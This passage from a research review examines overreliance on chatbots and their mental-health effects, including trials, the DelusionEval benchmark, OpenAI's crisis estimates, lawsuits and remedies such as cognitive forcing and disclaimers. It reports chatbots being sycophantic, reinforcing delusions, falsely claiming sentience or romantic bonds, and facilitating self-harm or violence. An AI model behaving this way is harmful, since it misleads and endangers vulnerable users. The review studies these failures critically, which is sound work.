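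In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had tried the suggestions. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how readily people try small suggestions, or say they did, since nobody checked what participants had actually done.

Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the chatbot's advice, and more than 60% did so when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes.

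That conclusion goes too far, because following sound advice about a serious problem is not overreliance. People should want more certainty before they act on a serious matter, but they may have had enough, since nearly all of the advice was safe. A filter replaced harmful replies, and the researchers estimate that even without it, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received any potentially harmful advice. To measure overreliance, the researchers would have had to let people receive bad advice, which would have been unethical.

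The advice did not make people feel better in the long run. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem reported lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People with the energy to try something new may have been doing better already. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or got noticeably worse, at similar rates in every group.

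The advice in the trial may still have been useful. Someone who takes a chatbot's suggestion and asks for a pay rise may get it without scoring any higher on a well-being questionnaire. The trial also tested only one conversation, so the result is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every night.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

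By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so without a comparison group, either change could be due to something else, such as the season. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who had started at the same level.

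Participants chose how long to talk, so the link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Most people also used it very little, for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged only 28, so the trial can't show what happens to people who spend hours a day with a companion.

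The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Those who talked to it by voice became less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage faded with heavier use. Neither emotional conversation nor a human-sounding voice created dependence in this trial, though these are the features one would most expect to do so.

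Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. The researchers measured trust at the end, so trust may have led to dependence or dependence to trust. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study suggests that sycophancy may add to dependence.

### Replies to people in crisis

Moore, Grabb and colleagues drew up standards for good therapy from ten documents that professional and health bodies in the US and UK publish or recommend. For example, a therapist should not go along with a delusion or enable suicidal thoughts, and should challenge a client's thinking when appropriate. The researchers then tested GPT-4o and other models, whose instructions included these standards. The models still expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy. Larger and newer models had the same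 problems.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They gave another model each conversation up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply, and had GPT-5.1 judge whether that reply showed any of 16 behaviours. Each test used the original conversation, so a good reply from the new model could not change the messages that followed. The table gives the share of replies with three kinds of harmful behaviour.

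| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Claims of a bond with the user | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

The first row is a misleading baseline. The researchers picked these conversations because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o produced far less delusional content on its second attempt (50.3%). GPT-5.4's rate was about 35 percentage points lower than that, and Grok 4.20's was higher. A company's larger model was not always safer than its smaller one. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers have since released successors to these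 models.

Long conversations made some chatbot behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. People who depend on a chatbot are the most likely to have conversations that long.

These rates apply to 18 people's worst conversations, so they don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. They may also make the newer models look worse than they are, because those models had to continue a conversation that another model had already led astray. GPT-5.4 might have kept the conversation from getting that far. On the other hand, the test leaves out features such as memory of earlier conversations, which could make a real chatbot behave worse.

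OpenAI's own tests have a similar selection problem. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old version was bound to score poorly. Outside clinicians' ratings suggest a smaller improvement. They judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o to people with possible delusions, psychosis or mania, and 52% fewer to people at risk of self-harm. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which shows how hard it is to define a good reply.

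### Conversations that reinforced delusions

The most detailed evidence on delusions comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues, who collected and analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. All 19 had experienced psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Some came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. Many believed that they had made a great scientific discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

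The researchers used a language model to label the messages. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it had feelings. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic.

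Participants expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence, discouraging it in only 16.7% of cases. (The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%.)

The researchers chose these people because something had gone wrong and left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the percentages describe such conversations but don't show how common they are. The model's labels are also imperfect. They matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, and two researchers who read every message marked as violent rejected 38% of them. They also checked all the messages marked as suicidal, so the counts of 69 and 82 are more reliable than the other figures.

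### How many users are in crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number, if 800 million people use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

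The last column uses the estimate of 800 million users that Luettgau and colleagues cite. The rows can't be added together because one person may show several signs.

When a condition is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate estimates of how many people have it. Suppose that 100 of every million users are in crisis, and a detection system finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 people per million, roughly 11 times the number actually in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it did not say in its announcement whether it corrected its estimates for them. Its system also misses people who never mention their symptoms, so the true figures could be higher or lower than the estimates.

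Even completely accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Some of these people would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week whether or not they used a chatbot, and some may be asking it for help.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Journalists often write of "AI psychosis", but psychosis usually also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Moore, Anthis and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions". Researchers disagree about whether chatbots cause these delusions, make them worse or are only part of their content.

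Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. The imagined machine was a symptom of their illness. Similarly, a person might talk to a chatbot all night because they are already becoming manic. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary by Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson, draws lessons from delusions linked to earlier media.

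Unlike an imaginary machine, a chatbot answers. Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues (2025) describe a "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a shared delusion, in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. If a user suggests that neighbours are sending signals and the chatbot treats this as an insight, the user may return with a stronger version of the belief, which the chatbot then builds on. The logs contain many such exchanges, and in experiments described in an earlier section, agreement made healthy people surer of themselves. There is therefore evidence for each step by which chatbots might worsen delusions, but no study has followed the whole process in patients and compared them with similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

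The claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic has less support. Psychiatrists have published a case of what they call new-onset psychosis associated with AI, and a review of psychiatric notes found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. But people also develop psychosis for the first time without chatbots. If one adult in 10,000 did so each year, there would be 80,000 cases a year among 800 million users, and many of those people would have used a chatbot shortly beforehand by coincidence. A few dozen cases can't show that chatbots increase that number.

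Better evidence would come from comparing how many people became ill among similar users of more and less sycophantic models. Companies have the conversations and hospitals have the medical records, but they seldom have both. Moore and colleagues call on companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

It also matters whether a false belief is a delusion. Someone who believes they have discovered faster-than-light travel because ChatGPT told them so, but gives up the idea when a physicist explains the mistake, has relied too much on a bad source. They need accurate feedback, as other misinformed users do. Someone who decides that the physicist is part of a conspiracy may be ill and may need a doctor, and more feedback may not help.

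### Lawsuits

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused or contributed to dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, and some claims concern GPT-4o in particular. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

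Press coverage has focused on the suicides of two teenagers: Sewell Setzer III, 14, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, who had used ChatGPT. Character.AI later announced it would stop offering open-ended role play to under-18s. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations and listed long conversations among the things it was working to improve.

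The claims in the seven lawsuits are allegations. As with the medical cases, chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it, particularly if they were already suicidal when they started confiding in it. A company can be at fault for an unsafe reply even if it did not change the outcome.

### Who is most vulnerable?

Trials offer only partial answers because they often exclude the people at greatest risk. The Therabot researchers screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The logs come only from people who had been harmed. Because the evidence of benefit and the evidence of harm come from different people, they can't be combined to estimate a net effect.

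In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who form strong attachments to others and people who avoid their own emotions were more likely to become lonelier. Older participants and those who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent on the chatbot. These findings were exploratory and provide only weak evidence. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice. The age pattern was the opposite of the one in Fang's trial, but following advice is different from depending on a chatbot emotionally, and different people may be prone to each.

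Isolation is a more plausible danger sign. If a chatbot endorses a strange new belief, a person with close friends will probably still hear an objection from one of them, but someone who talks only to the chatbot won't. Isolated people may also have the most to gain from chatbots, though. Moore, Grabb and colleagues cite a survey of more than a thousand Replika users, many of them lonely, in which some said the chatbot had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. Taking the chatbot away from such a person could also do harm.

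### Overreliance when no answer is simply correct

Overreliance usually means following a chatbot when it is wrong. That definition still works for the parts of an emotional conversation that have correct answers, such as whether aircraft can insert thoughts into someone's head or whether it is safe to stop a medicine suddenly. But no fact settles whether someone should forgive their sister. That depends on what the person values, and the chatbot has heard only one side of the quarrel.

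One alternative is to ask whether the person would stand by the decision later, with more information. Sharma and colleagues took a similar approach when they searched conversations with Claude for signs of regret. Regret is an imperfect guide because people can regret a good decision that turned out badly, and someone who still holds a false belief won't regret acting on it.

Another way to judge emotional reliance on a chatbot is to look at what it displaces. OpenAI considers such reliance concerning when attachment to the model comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. By this standard, someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then has it with their sister is relying on it well. But someone who confides only in the chatbot, every night for a year, may be relying on it too much even if each reply is kind and sensible, and tests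 that score replies one at a time would not detect the problem.

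## What helps people rely on chatbots the right amount?

Most remedies researchers have tested make people follow a machine's advice less often, but they can also lead people to reject correct advice. Links to accurate sources have done better. In one experiment, people given these links accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to writing and other open-ended work, and none of the experiments below covers a personal decision, such as whether to forgive a sister.

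### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are interruptions that push people to reason about a decision while they are making it. In hospitals they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions on 199 US adults recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was not a chatbot, suggested replacements, but for one meal in four it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

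One forcing design made people choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence as a percentage.

| Help from the AI | Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
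|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people agreed with it 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw its suggestion immediately. The designs did not differ reliably from one another. On a stricter measure, which counted only people who adopted the AI's whole replacement, the rate fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

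However, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals (57% versus 56%), so people must have lost nearly as much in total when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals the AI read correctly to about 67%, from 72% when people saw its suggestion immediately. That is a loss of about 5 points, compared with a gain of 19 when the AI was wrong. If these effects were the same at other error rates, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and would lower it by about 4 points if the AI was wrong 5% of the time. These estimates are rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be smaller.

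One way to limit the loss is to interrupt people only when it matters. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* calls for friction at "critical decision points". For example, a chatbot could ask someone to read the packet before it discusses a drug dose, but shorten an email without delay. This would also spare people a 30-second wait before every answer, which would soon become irritating.

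Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 3% to 6% among everyone else, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. But forcing made both groups much better at finding the main source of carbohydrates (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively).

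### Explanations, links and contradictions

An explanation could help people spot a wrong answer if they examine it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity and attributed to a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting details, three clickable sources, both or neither.

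| Answer came with | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Minutes spent on wrong answers | Rated quality of justification for wrong answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation cut the share who said they would ask one from 65.3% to 27.6%.

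Compared with a bare answer, an answer with sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Only the groups with sources agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions on which the wrong answer seemed plausible. Overall, people were right 44.5% of the time with bare answers and 52.6% with sources. People given sources took about 11 seconds longer when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

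Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, and participants opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they got nearly two thirds of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

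Outside the laboratory, a link may be less helpful. Biswas and Lin cite research showing that AI search tools often attach sources that don't reliably support the claims beside them. In their own logs, very few answers contained a web address. With a link to the agency's notice, the applicant can check the Friday deadline in seconds, but a link to a blog post that repeats last year's date might only make them more confident in the wrong date. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources raised people's confidence even when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

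Confidence labels can affect how accurate people think a chatbot's answer is, even when the labels carry no information. *When Should I Trust This?* showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had icons for sources, and others stated that the chatbot's confidence was high or low. The researchers assigned these confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated "high confidence" answers as slightly more accurate than "low confidence" ones, at 3.77 compared with 3.62 out of 5. The ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount. Participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on the answer.

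Interviews with eight chatbot users from the same research suggest why such labels can mislead. Some thought a confidence of 85% meant an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One assumed that a chatbot showing high confidence had already double-checked its answer, so she "wouldn't need to do that". This misunderstanding could lead people to rely too much on a chatbot even when its confidence label is accurate.

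A contradiction within an answer gave people a better clue that it was wrong. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues obtained for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. The researchers suggest highlighting contradictions for users, which might help the many people who missed them, but would not help when a chatbot consistently gives the same wrong deadline.

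### Assistants that hold back the answer

A chatbot could also make people think by giving them its reasoning but not its conclusion. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this on 400 people recruited online. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was good and bad about equally often.

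One group saw ordinary advice. A second had to work out the conclusion from GPT-4o's reasoning. A third saw coloured highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw a disclaimer at the end. The table gives the results for the logic questions, using the paired rates from the first section. Bo and colleagues also counted switching from one wrong option to another as accepting bad advice.

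| Form of the advice | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 63% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Disclaimer added | 71% | 56% |

Leaving out the conclusion and highlighting doubtful words both helped people reject bad advice. Both also seemed to make people reject good advice, though on the logic questions this could be due to chance. The evidence was clearer for the jars, where the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67% when GPT-4o left out its final calculation. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Some apparently decided the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort.

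None of the changes reliably improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. On logic questions, participants also became more confident, on average, after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers they needed to check.

Other designers have built assistants that give no advice. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes CASELy, a web program for developing students' social and emotional skills. CASELy presents a difficult situation at university and analyses the student's written response. It then asks questions one at a time, based only on what the student wrote, and ends with a summary in the student's own words. The designers call this Socratic dialogue.

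Four software-engineering students tried CASELy for about 15 minutes. The three who had the dialogue gave it an average user-experience score of 1.50, while the one who didn't gave it 0. Hassan and colleagues conclude that an assistant can help people trust it the right amount by limiting what it does. But the study measured how much the students liked the program, not whether they relied on it appropriately, and its control group was a single student.

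Some of the students' comments even suggest the opposite. One said that the program "tells you that you think correctly" whether or not you do. This sounds more like sycophancy, though the paper presents it as evidence that CASELy doesn't flatter people. Another student described the experience as talking with "someone real", which doesn't suggest that the program had limited its own authority.

A program that asks questions instead of giving advice can't lead people to follow bad advice. Its questions may help someone decide whether to forgive their sister, since the answer depends on their own values. They would be useless to an applicant who needs to know whether a deadline is Friday or Monday, because no one can work that out by reflection.

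### Teaching users

People can apply training to any chatbot, including one whose developer doesn't want to change its design, but the evidence that training helps is mostly indirect. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they understood seven terms related to AI and chatbots. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly. When it was right, their score made no detectable difference. Good training should produce this pattern, but people who know these terms may also be more careful, and teaching the terms to others might not make them more careful.

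The doctors in Pakistan who were misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's answers had all taken a course on AI, so training doesn't fully protect people. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompting clinicians as they made a decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about common reasoning errors. This suggests that a course should teach people a habit, such as writing down their own answer before they read the chatbot's.

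Teaching people to "check it online" could do harm. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People also need to know where to look. Lateral reading, which Biswas and Lin mention, teaches them to leave the page they are judging and look for independent evidence. For example, an applicant checking a date should go to the agency's own website, because other pages may all have copied the date from the same outdated notice.

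Practice with feedback helped participants in Jones and colleagues' study, and it might work better than general warnings. A course could have people answer questions from their own work, compare the chatbot's answers with a reliable key, and note which kinds of questions it gets wrong. The lessons would need updating because newer chatbots may make different mistakes.

### Second opinions

The easiest second opinion to get is from another chatbot. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could consult other AI tools. Those who opened more AI pages were more likely to answer correctly when the first chatbot was right, but opening them made no detectable difference when it was wrong. The second AI may have reduced underreliance by reassuring people who were about to reject a right answer.

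The experiment was a hard test of second opinions, because the researchers wrote questions that tend to confuse chatbots. A second chatbot would probably have made many of the same mistakes. People also chose whether to consult another AI, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

How much a second opinion helps depends on whether the two advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. The user can then check the 32 questions on which they disagree. But if the chatbots share 15 of their 20 errors, both are right on 75 questions and both are wrong on 15. When they agree, they are right only 83% of the time, little better than one chatbot alone, and a user who checks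 only the disagreements will miss 15 of each chatbot's 20 errors.

The best result so far for second opinions from other models comes from the trial described earlier, in which doctors saw a traffic-light rating of each ChatGPT suggestion based on three models' assessments. But those doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, so the ratings may not be the only reason they scored higher.

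A human expert's mistakes are less likely to match a chatbot's, especially if the expert has information that the chatbot lacks. A doctor can examine a rash, and an official at the agency can read this year's notice. Consulting them takes an appointment or a phone call, though, and many people used the chatbot to avoid that. A person without expertise may be no help, and Jones and colleagues' human advisers often made false statements even when defending the right answer. A friend who looks up the question and reads out an AI summary isn't an independent source.

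### What users prefer

Developers may have little reason to adopt a remedy that their users dislike. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people found GPT-4o's ordinary advice more helpful than any of the three altered versions. Highlighting doubtful words also made them rate the advice as less accurate, even though its wording was the same. A company that chose between these designs by user ratings would keep the ordinary version.

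Kim and colleagues found that people can give higher ratings to a design that misleads them. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with the answer from 68.2% to 76.9%. People were also more satisfied with the answers that included an explanation, and their rating of the justification's quality rose from 3.90 to 5.44.

The explanation can still help overall. When Theta was right, adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement from 73.4% to 79.9%, a gain of 6.5 points. When Theta was wrong, the explanation lowered the share of correct answers by 8.7 points. At those rates, people would answer more questions correctly with the explanation unless the chatbot was wrong more than about 43% of the time. So the design that users prefer could be the better one for an accurate chatbot, unless a single error could be very harmful.

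The conflict between preference and accuracy is also weaker for cognitive forcing than Buçinca and colleagues suggest. They report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But on average, people trusted the AI about as much with forcing as without (3.72 versus 3.91 out of 5) and were about as keen to use it (3.62 versus 3.78), and both differences could be due to chance. People did find the forcing designs more complex. The people who trusted and liked the AI most did worst when it was wrong, but trusting people would be expected to do so with any design, and this doesn't prove that an effective design must be unpopular.

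Companies would have a stronger reason to prevent overreliance if users discovered chatbots' errors. In *When Should I Trust This?*, the researchers told people whether the answer was correct after they had rated the screenshots. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. In ordinary use, people often never learn that an answer was wrong, so an overconfident chatbot can keep its good reputation.

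### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is easy to add and hardly slows anyone down. Bo and colleagues tested one that told people to verify the information because the chatbot might not have "complete information about your context". On the logic questions, it was the only change that seemed to improve both kinds of reliance. People accepted 71% of good advice instead of 66%, and rejected 56% of bad advice instead of 44%.

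Neither improvement was reliable on its own. The researchers also divided people's acceptance rate for good advice by their acceptance rate for bad advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But one result at that level among a dozen comparisons is weak evidence. The researchers compared three designs with ordinary advice on two tasks, and analysed the jar estimates in three ways. The disclaimer also did not reliably improve the ratio for the jars.

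The disclaimer appeared on all the advice, so it couldn't show people which advice was bad. If it did help, it may have done so by prompting people to reread the argument, which can reveal a mistake in a logic puzzle but not in a deadline given without explanation. Its effect might fade with repetition. Participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears too often. They suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely. They also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on a chatbot's wrong guidance.

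General warnings have not always been enough. Jones and colleagues told participants that their adviser might be wrong, but most still followed it when they had no feedback. Disclaimers can also fail to help readers spot a dangerous mistake. One of the wrong answers in *When Should I Trust This?* gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, as 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct figure. Both this answer and the correct one ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional. It would have been more useful to tell the reader to compare the dose with the one on the packet.

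### Laws on claimed credentials and AI therapy

Some US states have passed laws to stop chatbots from claiming authority they don't have. In October 2025, California enacted AB 489, which forbids AI developers to suggest, through titles, wording or design, that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. SB 243, enacted the same month, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Both laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Illinois had gone further in August 2025, barring companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. Under the Illinois law, therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own.

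Banning chatbots from claiming false credentials may do little to reduce overreliance, since the "doctor" label in Shekar and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate answers. The ban is still worthwhile, because people shouldn't have to work out whether a "Licensed CBT Therapist" on a companion site is real. But a chatbot can also sound authoritative without claiming a licence, for example by citing an "official notice" it has never read.

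Telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect their judgement either, since agreement swayed Cheng and colleagues' participants about as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person. The rule on suicidal thoughts governs what the chatbot does, so it could help even users who ignore every notice.

Illinois's restriction could cause underreliance as well as prevent harm. It may protect people in crisis from therapy programs that no clinician supervises, but it may also deprive people with milder symptoms of a treatment that has helped participants in short trials. Some of them may confide in a general chatbot instead, which might not leave them worse off, since ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as a therapy app in Kuta and colleagues' small trial. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by comparing people with similar symptoms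 in Illinois and neighbouring states, before and after the law, and recording where they sought help and whether they recovered.
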